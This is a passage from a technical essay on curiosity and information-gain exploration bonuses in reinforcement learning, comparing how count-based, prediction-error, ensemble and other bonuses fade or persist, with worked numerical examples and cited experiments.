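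In discussing learning, they suggest raising the bonus's weight when the expected information gain is small, but in discussing regret, they suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it as the agent grows confident. The second suggestion is risky for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option, because a falling weight makes a 1/N bonus fade even sooner.

### The cost of fading slowly

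A bonus that falls slowly also has a drawback, because it can keep the agent choosing a worse action for longer. Suppose one action is better by 0.01 coins, the agent's estimates are accurate, and it has tried the better action so often that only the worse one still has a noticeable bonus. With a weight of 1, a two-outcome novelty bonus of 1/(2N) can make the agent choose the worse action until that action's count reaches about 50, compared with about 10,000 for a bonus of 1/√N.

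| Advantage of the better action | 1/(2N) can override it until N is about | 1/√N can override it until N is about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 coins | 5 | 100 |
| 0.01 coins | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 coins | 500 | 1,000,000 |

Multiplying each count by the advantage gives the total loss. With the 1/(2N) bonus, the loss is about half a coin in every row. With the 1/√N bonus, it rises from 10 coins to 100 and then 1,000, so the loss from this slower-fading bonus is largest when the two actions are nearly equal.

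But the calculation assumes accurate estimates, and a learning agent doesn't start with those. For a lever that pays about half the time, the typical error after 50 pulls is 0.07 coins, seven times the 0.01 advantage, so an agent that stops there is largely guessing which action is better. After 10,000 pulls, the error is 0.005, half the advantage. The agent needs roughly all of the many extra tries to learn which action is better, even though they look like the effect of a hidden reward to someone who already knows.

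The choice therefore depends on whether exploring too little or too much does more harm. If missing a slightly better action matters little and each try takes a lot of resources, a 1/N bonus may be preferable despite the risk of lock-out. If the agent will act for a very long time, even a small permanent loss on each step eventually adds up to more than the loss from the extra exploration under a 1/√N bonus.

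### Payments that vanish and totals that do not

A bonus can tend to zero while its total grows without limit. The total grows as ½ ln N if the bonus at the Nth observation is 1/(2N), and as 2√N if it is 1/√N.

| Observations | 1/(2N): latest payment | 1/(2N): total so far | 1/√N: latest payment | 1/√N: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 198.5 |
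| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 7.2 | 0.001 | 1,998.5 |

A policy that maximises the sum of task reward and a bonus that is never negative gives up no more task reward than it gains in bonus. A finite total bonus therefore limits how much task reward the agent can lose, but only if the agent plans for the whole sum.

Information gain has such a ceiling when the agent is choosing among a limited set of models. The reason is a chain rule from *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011). Let h be the history so far, h′ a longer history that begins with h, and h″ one that is longer still. Writing g(h′‖h) for the information gained between h and h′, the rule is

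E[g(h″‖h)] = g(h′‖h) + E[g(h″‖h′)],

where the average is over what the agent expects to see after h′. Applying the rule one observation at a time shows that the expected one-step gains add up to the expected gain over the whole run. For a countable set of models, this is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the final belief. Entropy over a countable set cannot be negative, so the expected total can never exceed the entropy of the prior.

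The earlier agent with two candidate payoff rates, 50 and 80 per cent, expects to gain 0.051 nats of information from its first pull. Its prior has 0.693 nats of entropy, so the total it can expect to gain from all its pulls is at most 0.693 nats. This limit is finite only if the prior's entropy is finite, which is true for any finite set of models but not for every infinite set.

The total information gain has no such ceiling for an agent that allows every payoff rate between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues note that the information from T tosses of a coin with an unknown bias grows as ln T, because the agent can always estimate the bias more finely. Each extra decimal place of precision takes about 100 times as many tosses and adds another 2.3 nats. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that total novelty in problems with many states similarly grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes,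 whatever policy the agent follows.

Discounting usually keeps the planned total finite. With a fixed set of states and actions, the discounted total is at most g/(1 − γ), where g is the largest expected gain available now. For a lever with counts (1, 1) and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.93 nats. Sun and colleagues construct an exception, an endless supply of levers with more and more possible outcomes. New levers become available so quickly that the gains grow faster than any discount factor can shrink them. A finite total therefore requires some limit on how fast new things to learn become available.

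The chain rule holds only on average. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, an agent drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of its one-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between its current and original beliefs rose and fell, and the two ended far apart. Some observations move a belief back towards where it started, but these moves still count as positive gains. An agent that receives the realised gain after every step can therefore collect more bonus in a single run than its net change in belief.

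A limit on how much an agent can learn can also limit its regret. In *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) study a method that weighs the expected loss from each choice against its expected information gain. In one version, total discounted regret is at most √(ΨH₀/(1 − γ)), where Ψ is the largest ratio of squared one-step loss to a discounted measure of information, and H₀ is the total information the agent has to learn, in nats. Large losses are acceptable only when they bring a lot of information, and that information is limited to H₀.

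### When the bonus provably reaches zero

The count formulas apply to problems with discrete states and actions. Caron and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds where the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. Their main assumption is *posterior consistency*, meaning that the agent's belief concentrates around the true function as data accumulate. Under this condition, the information gain from a given transition tends to zero in probability, so the value of any policy with the bonus included converges to its value for the task reward alone.

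How fast the bonus falls depends on how hard the function is to learn. For a Gaussian process belief that matches the function's smoothness α, Caron and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of input dimensions. With d = 2 and α = 2, this is n^(−1/3), so cutting the bonus tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With d = 6 and the same α, it takes 100,000 times as much, while a lever with a simple count needs only ten times as much. The Gaussian process rate is for data gathered passively or at random, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

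All these results require data to keep arriving where the agent measures the bonus. A million observations in one room give the agent little information about the next room if the two follow different rules. Sun and colleagues describe a world in two disconnected parts, where counts in the part the agent cannot reach never rise. They prove that their agent tries every action in every state infinitely often if the world is finite and random actions can eventually lead from any state to any other. But that agent seeks only information, and one that also pursues a task reward can choose to stop exploring. In the lock-out example, the count of the risky action stalls at about 800, and its novelty stays at or above roughly 0.001 nats however long the agent plays.

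## Bonuses that never reach zero: noise and approximate counts

An agent that sees through a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so counting how often it has seen each image is not useful. Computing an exact belief over the weights of a neural network usually takes too much computation. Designers therefore replace information gain with quantities that a network can estimate, and some of these never fall to zero.

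### Four bonuses on one fair coin

The simplest substitute is prediction error, the bonus that could make an agent prefer the worse of two levers. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and suppose the coin lands heads with probability p while the agent predicts the value p̂. The average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p̂ − p)².

Learning shrinks the second term to zero but leaves the first, the coin's variance, which is 0.25 for a fair coin.

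*Predictive entropy*, the entropy of the agent's forecast, has the same defect. *Learning progress* is the kind of reward Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In its simplest form, the agent computes its error on an observation before and after updating its model on it, and receives the difference as its reward. The table compares these with information gain at counts where the agent's estimate is exactly one half.

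| Heads and tails counted | Squared prediction error | Predictive entropy (nats) | Learning progress | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0.193 |
| (10, 10) | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.0232 | 0.0244 |
| (100, 100) | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Learning progress follows information gain closely here, but partly because the agent measures its progress on the same toss it just learned from. At (1, 1) the estimate is already correct, so the next toss can only make it worse. If the coin lands heads, the estimate moves to two thirds. This lowers the error on that toss from 0.25 to 0.11, but raises the average error on future tosses from 0.25 to 0.278.

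With counts, this effect fades, but many neural networks learn at a fixed rate instead of averaging over all past data. If every toss moves the estimate 1 per cent of the way towards the latest result, the error on that toss falls by about 2 per cent. The learning-progress bonus then settles near 0.005.

The attraction to randomness is usually called the *noisy-television problem*, after work by Burda and colleagues in 2018. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) recounts how an agent with a prediction-error bonus would watch white noise on a television forever, because the random pixels remained the most surprising thing in the room. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes the case where the television is already on from the case where the agent can produce the noise itself with a remote control.

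### Information gain on a noisy hill

Caron and colleagues compared three of these bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added random noise to the car's movement, either the same everywhere or stronger at high speed and near the valley floor. While the car moved at random, an ensemble of neural networks learned the dynamics, updating every 64 steps.

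Information gain fell towards zero under both kinds of noise, as the convergence proof predicts. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero. Predictive entropy also stayed higher when the noise varied from place to place, although more data could not reduce this extra uncertainty.

Agents then had 1,000 steps to solve the task. Each agent planned by simulating ten trajectories of up to 100 steps in its learned model. The numbers are successful runs out of 20.

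| Bonus | Constant noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

The two bonuses still performed differently under constant noise, even though it adds the same amount of entropy everywhere. Caron and colleagues attribute this difference to errors in the learned model. Planning also mattered, since agents that added the same bonuses to past rewards but did not plan ahead scored −1,000 on average under constant noise, the same as an agent that moved at random.

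### Counting without a table

A *pseudo-count* recovers a count from a model that assigns a probability to each observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation now and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen it once more. If the model were simply counting, these would equal N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1) for some count N and total n. Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses this formula, which comes from a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues. If one more sighting would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.286, the pseudo-count N is 5 and the bonus 1/√N is 0.447.

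This bonus fades only if the model recognises new observations as similar to old ones. A screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ different images. If the model treats each image as distinct, nearly all of them will have a low count and the bonus will stay high. The bonus can fade if the model has learned to recognise the images as "static", or if the count is of how often the agent watches the screen instead of which images it sees.

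Forgetting keeps the bonus from reaching zero. Suppose the model's probability ρ for an observation moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1 each time the agent sees it, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 each time the agent sees something else. The pseudo-count formula then reduces to N = ρ(1 − α)/α. For an observation that occurs a quarter of the time, with α = 0.01, the pseudo-count settles around 25 and the bonus around 0.2, however long the agent continues.

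Some methods deliberately reset their visit counts at the start of each episode. Hou and colleagues describe *episodic* count bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching any state it has not yet visited in the current episode. An agent that reaches the same state once in each of 100 episodes receives a bonus of 1 each time, for a total of 100. A bonus of 1/√N, with N counted across all episodes, would total 18.6. The reset helps an agent that must cross familiar ground to reach new places, but it also means the bonus never fades over training.

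*Random network distillation* avoids counting. A network with fixed random weights, the target, turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The target always gives the same output for the same state, so what the second network has to learn is not random. "The coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails" are two states, and the bonus for both can fall to zero.

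For that to happen, the second network must be able to match the target on everything the agent sees. If it can't distinguish two equally common states whose target outputs are 0 and 1, its best output is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 for both. Training on new states can also make the network worse on old ones, which raises their bonuses again. A screen of random pixels keeps producing new states.

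*Ensemble disagreement* comes closest to information gain. Several networks with different starting weights learn from the same experience, and the bonus measures how much their predictions differ. Caron and colleagues show that, if the ensemble represents the agent's belief, expected information gain equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of its predictions, which is the earlier entropy formula with the averages taken over the networks. If two networks predict payoff rates of 50 and 80 per cent for a lever, their disagreement is 0.051 nats, the same as for the earlier agent with those two candidate rates. If both predict 50 per cent, the disagreement is zero, even though the outcome of the next pull is random.

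The bonus reaches zero when the networks agree, even if they are wrong. Networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake, so the bonus can disappear while there is still something to learn. The bonus from an ensemble of M networks also can't exceed ln M nats, which is 2.3 nats for ten networks. For comparison, the first move in the pymdp tutorial's grid has an exact information gain of 2.9.

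Small ensembles can still work well in practice. On a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues found that Gaussian processes, which they regard as the better measure of uncertainty, explored only marginally better than an ensemble. They saw no appreciable improvement with more than ten networks. A single network is not enough, however, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that treating one trained model as the whole belief makes the information gain zero by definition. All the model's uncertainty then looks like noise, even when it comes from missing knowledge.

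### Removing the noise

Another approach keeps prediction error but subtracts the part that learning cannot remove. Bhaskara and Wang train a small second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each update of the main model. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction. After many flips of a fair coin, both are 0.25, so the bonus is 0.

They tested this on a 30-by-30 grid whose left half followed fixed rules and whose right half was pure noise. Late in training, the agent spent about 70 per cent of its steps in the learnable half, compared with about 95 per cent for an agent that knew the true noise level and none for one with a plain prediction-error bonus. If the critic's estimate of the noise in an area is too low, the agent keeps visiting that area and collects data that correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high may last longer, because it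 keeps the agent away from the data that would correct it.

Subtracting too much creates the opposite fault. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes the bonus

E − λ ln(1 + [A − αE′]₊/σ²),

where E is the estimated reducible uncertainty, A is a measure of noise, E′ is the reducible uncertainty expected a few steps ahead, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The constants λ, α and σ² are the designer's choice. When the agent has learned everything, E and E′ are zero, but the penalty for noise remains. With λ = 1 and A = σ², the bonus stays at −0.69. A lasting aversion to noisy places is as much a hidden reward as a lasting attraction to them.

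Hou and colleagues instead fix learning progress with a method called learning progress monitoring, which measures the model's error on each new observation before the model trains on it. A second network predicts the average error of the model's previous version, and the bonus is the difference between the two errors on a logarithmic scale. This removes the advantage the model gets from being retested on an observation it has just learned from. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This lower bound does not guarantee that a transition with a larger bonus is more informative, although they call the relationship monotone.

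One experiment tested robustness to noise in a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
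| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method in the last row ignores details that have nothing to do with the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. That does not help when the agent's own action switches the noise on. Learning progress monitoring lost the least, but in the noisy version it led the ensemble by six percentage points, and its results had a standard deviation of almost 15. Without noise, the ensemble explored more than learning progress monitoring did.

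In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress monitoring reached the most places in both noisy versions: 1,434 with a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up random pictures. Without noise, an episodic method did best with 1,276. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps. A test that requires a bonus to only fall over time would wrongly reject this behaviour.

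Even a bonus computed from counts can favour noisy places for a while. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put an agent on a grid where lava ended the episode and ice made the agent slip at random. With a pure information-gain bonus, the agent explored more thoroughly than with the alternatives, but it kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not account for irreducible randomness. Another explanation is that the ice takes longer to learn. Their model gives real observations so much weight that after a single visit to ordinary floor it predicts the outcome with about 99 per cent certainty, but it needs many visits to estimate the odds of each slip on the ice.

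Their other agent, which learned its own representation of the world, received a bonus for changes in its estimate of the current state. This bonus, called state information gain, can persist when transitions are random. Yet Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) found in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* that a similar bonus was robust to random observations that hindered a prediction-error agent in mazes. The difference may depend on whether the learned state includes the noise.

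### Bonuses for language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, a tool that returned new random text at every call would be a noisy television. Direct tests of this seem to be rare, although several recent methods use bonuses that such a tool could inflate. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar past states. Random text that never resembled earlier text would keep n low and the bonus high. The full method scored more than twice as high as the baseline on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but it also uses a memory of written tips, so the result does not show how much the bonus contributed.

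*Count Counts* (2025) limits the damage in two ways. In mathematics problems where the model cannot run code, the bonus ignores any code in the answer, because that code is irrelevant noise. The paper also caps how far the bonus can change an answer's training score, so novelty cannot turn a below-average answer into one that training reinforces. If the cap is 50 per cent and an answer scores −1 relative to the average, the bonus can raise it to −0.5 at most.

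The training method can also prevent a fading bonus from losing its influence. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common for language models, the model attempts a task several times. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, and one earns a bonus of 0.001 while the others earn nothing. The rescaled scores are 1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for the rest. A bonus of 1 would give the same scores, so shrinking the bonus makes no difference when the task rewards are tied.

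Results in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) are consistent with this, though the experiments rewarded the agent's predictions and did not test noise. Adding that reward to GRPO cut a small model's success rate on 140 tasks from 17.9 per cent to zero. In another set of runs, the success rate was 0.7 per cent with the usual version of the reward and 52.9 per cent with a version labelled "mean-only", which presumably omits the division by the standard deviation.

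*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to methods that reward a language model for producing text it considers improbable. Such rewards measure the model's uncertainty about its own output, but a curiosity bonus should depend on how well the agent predicts its environment. The paper also notes that a deployed model's weights are fixed, so the agent needs another component that learns from what it observes.

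### An alarm and a distracting display

Even a bonus that fades can favour noise over information. Viteri and colleagues prove this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's prior gives probability one half to "never", a quarter to the first possible time, an eighth to the next, and so on.

On its first step, the agent chooses between *inspection* and *play*, and the choice is permanent. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but permanently switches off a display. Play shows a random digit and colour and keeps the display on. After that, steps alternate between the display and the alarm. In play mode, the agent chooses the display's digit and a fair coin flip determines its colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. The alarm readings are the same in both modes.

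An agent that inspects loses no information, because it could imitate the display by tossing its own coin, whereas an agent that plays can't make up for the inspection it skipped. The alarm might still ring after any length of silence, so no finite record settles the question in every possible world.

The *count bonus* for an observation is 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count of its label. There are four labels, and each pseudo-count starts at 1. After inspection, the agent sees the same label at almost every step, so its total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. In play mode, it can spread its observations over more labels and collect at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps, the maximum after inspection is 18, and play mode can yield at least 18.3. At 10,000 steps, these figures are 202 and 279. For any fixed horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus therefore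 skips inspection, even though the bonus for each label shrinks as its count grows.

With prediction rewards, the agent earns −log₂ of the probability it gave to each observation. The first step earns 2 bits on average in either mode. Each display step then earns 1 bit in play mode, because the colour is random, and nothing after inspection. With a discount factor of 0.9, the display steps in play mode earn 4.7 bits in total. The alarm steps earn at least as much in play mode as after inspection, so play mode earns more in total at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The same is true if the reward is minus the probability.

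*Empowerment* rewards an agent for control, measured as the most information its actions can carry about a later observation. In play mode, the agent controls the digit, which gives 1 bit of empowerment whenever the later observation comes from the display. After inspection, the agent controls nothing, so empowerment also favours play.

Information gain is higher for inspection than for waiting at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because inspection resolves a fifty-fifty question on the first step, which provides 1 bit. Without discounting, both modes provide the same total over an infinite run. That total is 2 bits, the entropy of the prior, because waiting eventually removes the remaining uncertainty on average.

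### Four facts at once or three in stages

Rewarding changes in belief is not always enough either. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, four unknown bits give 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

The table gives the undiscounted total for four rewards. The absolute reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the worlds. The Brier reward is the sum of the squared changes, and the Hellinger reward is the sum of the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

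| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent given the absolute or Hellinger reward prefers the action that reveals less at any discount factor of 0.9 or more. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, which is a total absolute change of 1, so three such steps give 3. A single step gives at most 2, even if it reveals everything, so the agent gets more reward by learning slowly.

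Information gain avoids this because, by the chain rule, its expected bonuses add up to the total fall in entropy. The expected Brier bonuses likewise add up to the change in the sum of the squared probabilities. Bonuses that cancel out of the return use a similar sum.

Viteri and colleagues generalise this in a theorem that assumes finite sets of possible worlds, actions and observations, a prior that gives every world nonzero probability, and a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's belief. (Strictly convex means that the score of a mixture of two different beliefs is always lower than the same mixture of their scores.) The theorem also assumes that the agent's total reward is the expected undiscounted change in this score over an unlimited run.

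Under these conditions, if the records from one policy can be used to imitate those from another as accurately as desired, but not the reverse, the first policy is more informative and always earns more. If some available policy can imitate all the others in this way, the policies with the highest reward are exactly those that can do so. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises only this reward, and it does not establish whether a learning algorithm would find the best policy. It does not cover the alarm, because the delay has infinitely many possible values. This is how two policies that differ in what they reveal can both earn 2 bits.

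## Keeping the bonus independent of preferences

An agent that seeks information learns useless facts as readily as useful ones. This is wasteful if the designer has one task in mind, but it can help if the task may change.

### Information gain and value of information

The *value of information* is the extra task reward an agent expects from learning a fact before choosing. The decision analyst Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966. A year later, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that updates its belief correctly and then takes the action it expects to be best.

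Suppose the right lever pays either 50 or 80 per cent of the time, and the agent thinks the two rates equally likely. It already knows the left lever's rate. The table gives the value of learning the right lever's rate before making a single pull.

| Left lever's rate | Expected coins without the fact | Expected coins with the fact | Value of information (coins) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
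| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.693 |

The fact is most valuable when the two levers look equally good, and it has no value when the agent would make the same choice whatever it learned. The information gain, though, is the same in every row. A fact can carry a lot of information and still have no value. For example, reading a random ten-digit serial number stamped inside the machine would give the agent about 23 nats of information but wouldn't earn it any coins.

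Value of information, used as a bonus, needs no weight because it is measured in coins, and it is zero when learning cannot improve a decision. But computing it exactly over a long game requires solving the planning problem that a bonus is supposed to avoid. The bonus also changes whenever the task reward changes.

### A definition of independence

Let b(h, x, R) be the bonus for taking action x after history h when the task reward is R. The bonus is *independent of preferences* if

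b(h, x, R) = b(h, x, R′)

for every history, every action and every pair of task rewards. Information gain computed from counts passes. Value of information fails, because learning a payoff rate is worth nothing once coins are worthless.

The history has to stay fixed because the task reward affects the bonus indirectly. An agent that wants coins will pull the right lever more often than one that wants blanks, so its count for that lever rises faster and its bonus falls faster. The two agents end up with different bonuses even though both use the same formula, which doesn't take preferences into account.

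When a single formula combines preferences with information, the designer can apply the definition to each term. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes an agent's goals as a separate probability distribution over the observations it wants. The agent minimises the KL divergence of its predicted observations from this distribution. The divergence equals a term that compares predictions with goals, minus the information gain about hidden states. The distribution of wanted observations does not appear in the information gain, so changing the goals does not change that term.

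A term can meet the definition and still act as a hidden reward. Millidge and colleagues show that minimising the same divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected log preference plus the entropy of the predicted observations. This entropy is also independent of preferences, but it can persist after the agent has learned everything. Suppose an agent can produce either of two outcomes at will, and its goal distribution gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it maximised only the expected log preference, it would always produce the first. With the entropy term, it produces the second a tenth of the time, indefinitely. People often choose similarly in experiments, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

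### When the goal comes after the data

Kandemir and Çelikok give a mathematical reason to prefer a bonus that does not depend on the task reward, or *goal*. In their model, an adversary announces a new goal before each episode. The goals are *adaptive* if the adversary chooses them after seeing the agent's data.

Suppose a door opens at random onto one of 100 equally likely rooms, and the agent has gone through it 1,000 times. By chance, it has entered half of the rooms 8 times each and the other half 12 times each. A new goal pays one coin for entering any of the 50 less visited rooms. Going through the door is worth 0.5 coins on average, but the agent estimates 0.4 from its data.

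A bonus of three times the typical error for a goal chosen in advance can be too small. After 1,000 visits, that error would be only 0.016 coins, so the bonus raises the door's score to about 0.45. If a second door offers a guaranteed 0.47 coins, the agent takes the second door, collects no more data about the first, and loses 0.03 coins in every later episode.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen to Bayes-UCBVI, whose bonus covers only the uncertainty in the value of the current goal. Their adversary first offers a goal that makes the agent gather data, then rewards the outcomes that came up less often than their true probabilities would predict. With enough possible outcomes, lock-out is almost certain, and regret over K episodes is at least of order K/ln K. The adversary chooses goals using only the agent's history, so the same problem could arise without a hostile opponent,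 for example if an agent sets its own goals from its experience or a designer studies the agent's records before choosing its next task.

Novelty avoids this because it measures uncertainty about the whole distribution of rooms. By Pinsker's inequality, it gives the same limit on the average error in the expected payoff for every goal that pays between 0 and 1 coin. In the example, a prior with one imaginary visit to each room reduces the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.09 coins. The agent's novelty is then about 0.045 nats, so the limit is √(0.045/2), or 0.15 coins, which exceeds the shortfall.

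The calibrated form of novelty is several times larger still. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, with a uniform prior, it keeps the agent's scores optimistic with high probability for every possible sequence of goals at once. This guarantee comes from covering the whole distribution, and older count-based methods that do the same also provide it. The result therefore supports making the bonus independent of preferences more than it supports using information gain.

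### The price of covering every goal

A bonus large enough for every goal is larger than necessary for most of them. After n visits to an action with X possible outcomes, a score that is optimistic for all goals at once will sometimes overestimate one of them by an amount of order √(X/n). The error for a single goal fixed in advance is of order 1/√n. If the possible outcomes are 100 rooms, the first error is larger by a factor of about ten.

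Kandemir and Çelikok also work out the effect on regret. The table shows how regret grows on their hardest problems, which have S states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column compares the rates when S is 10,000.

| Goals and agent | Regret over K episodes | Relative to a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goals fixed in advance | √(SK) | 1 |
| Adaptive goals, best possible agent | S^(3/4) √K | 10 |
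| Adaptive goals, best agent that does not learn from past goals | S√K | 100 |

Learning from past goals helps because an adversary who knows the true probabilities reveals something about them through the goals it chooses. If it keeps rewarding the same 50 rooms, the agent can infer that those rooms are probably more common than its data suggest. Active inference treats preferences as fixed inputs, so its agents cannot make this inference, and the calibrated agent achieves only the rate in the last row. An agent that made it would do better, but its belief would depend on its goals, and so would any bonus it computed from that belief. Keeping the bonus strictly independent of preferences therefore worsens performance even here.

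These results are for worst cases. The episodes have only two steps, the adversary also chooses where each one starts, and the regret is an average over a random set of problems. The agent that achieves the middle rate has to know the adversary's strategy. The comparison with Bayes-UCBVI changes both the prior and the bonus, so it does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

### Information and reward as separate objectives

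Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, take a different approach to independence, arguing that information should not be a kind of reward. A rat that shares a potato chip has less left, while a student who shares an idea still has it. A second chip is also as good as the first, but telling someone the capital of the United States is worth nothing if they already know it.

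They propose five axioms for the value of an observation:

- It depends only on how the observation changes the agent's memory.
- It is zero if and only if the memory does not change.
- It is never negative.
- It is higher when the change is more specific.
- It declines towards zero as learning settles.

Together, these conditions make the value of information independent of preferences and make it vanish as data accumulates. Information gain satisfies them if the memory is a probability distribution. The conditions also cover simpler memories, such as a list of places visited.

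Peterson and Verstynen give the agent separate policies for information and reward instead of adding the two together. At every step, the agent subtracts a "boredom threshold" from the latest information value and compares the result with the latest reward. It follows the information policy if the result is larger and the reward policy otherwise. Peterson and Verstynen prove that this agent explores every state until there is nothing left to learn and then converges on the best rewards. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, unlimited time and rewards that are never certain.

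The separation is incomplete because the agent still has to compare nats with coins, so the choice of units matters. Measuring information in bits would multiply every value by 1.44 and delay the point at which the agent gets bored. The threshold therefore acts partly as a bonus weight. The choice between policies also depends on the latest reward, although the information value does not.

In a longer version of the paper, Peterson and Verstynen tested the scheme on four sets of levers, the largest with 121. In the hardest set, the best lever paid 2 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent. The scheme collected more reward there than any of the alternatives, including an agent that added information gain to its reward. On the other sets, the established methods also did well. Peterson and Verstynen report regret at or near zero on all four sets, but no agent can guarantee this in the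 usual sense of regret, because an agent that has to try a lever to learn its rate gives up coins whenever that lever turns out to be worse.

### Priors and categories as hidden preferences

A bonus can satisfy the definition of independence and still favour some outcomes, because its formula depends on the designer's choices, including the prior. If the left lever starts with prior counts of (1, 1) and the right with (10, 10), the first pull of the left has a novelty of 0.193 nats and the first pull of the right only 0.024. The left lever's novelty is therefore eight times as high before the agent has tried either. Real observations eventually outweigh the prior counts, but the agent may have stopped exploring by then.

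Imaginary observations can also change the estimated reward. The prior in Bayes-UCBVI includes visits to an imaginary state that gives more reward than any real one. Kandemir and Çelikok note that these visits act as a bonus in their own right, which falls as 1/N. A single imaginary coin works the same way. If five of ten real pulls produced a coin, adding the imaginary one raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.545. This kind of bonus depends on the agent's preferences, because an agent that wanted blanks would need an imaginary blank instead.

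The list of possible outcomes matters even more. Suppose both levers pay half the time, but when the left one doesn't pay, a lamp flashes in one of ten colours. The left lever then has 11 outcomes and the right has two. At a total count of 100, the approximation (m − 1)/(2N) gives a novelty of 10/200, or 0.05 nats, for the left lever and 1/200, or 0.005 nats, for the right. With a weight of one coin per nat, the agent would give up as much as 0.045 coins a pull to use the lever with the lamp. The left lever's novelty falls to 0.005 nats only when its count reaches about 1,000.

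The bonus measures information correctly, because the lamp does give the agent more to learn. Of the left lever's 0.05 nats, 0.005 are about how often it gives a reward and 0.045 are about how common each colour is. If there is a mistake, it is in asking the agent to learn about the colours.

Outcomes that never happen can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a designer lists 11 outcomes and starts each with a count of 1, but only two ever occur. When the total count reaches 100, those two might have counts of 46 and 45, while the other nine still have 1 each. The exact novelty is then 0.043 nats, because the agent still treats the other nine as possible.

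A designer can correct this in several ways. If the colours are equally likely, the designer can build that into the model, which leaves only the payoff rate to learn. Dividing the novelty by m − 1 removes the advantage of having more outcomes, but the result is essentially a count bonus. The designer can also merge the colours into a single outcome, "blank", but this requires knowing enough about the task to tell which differences are safe to ignore.

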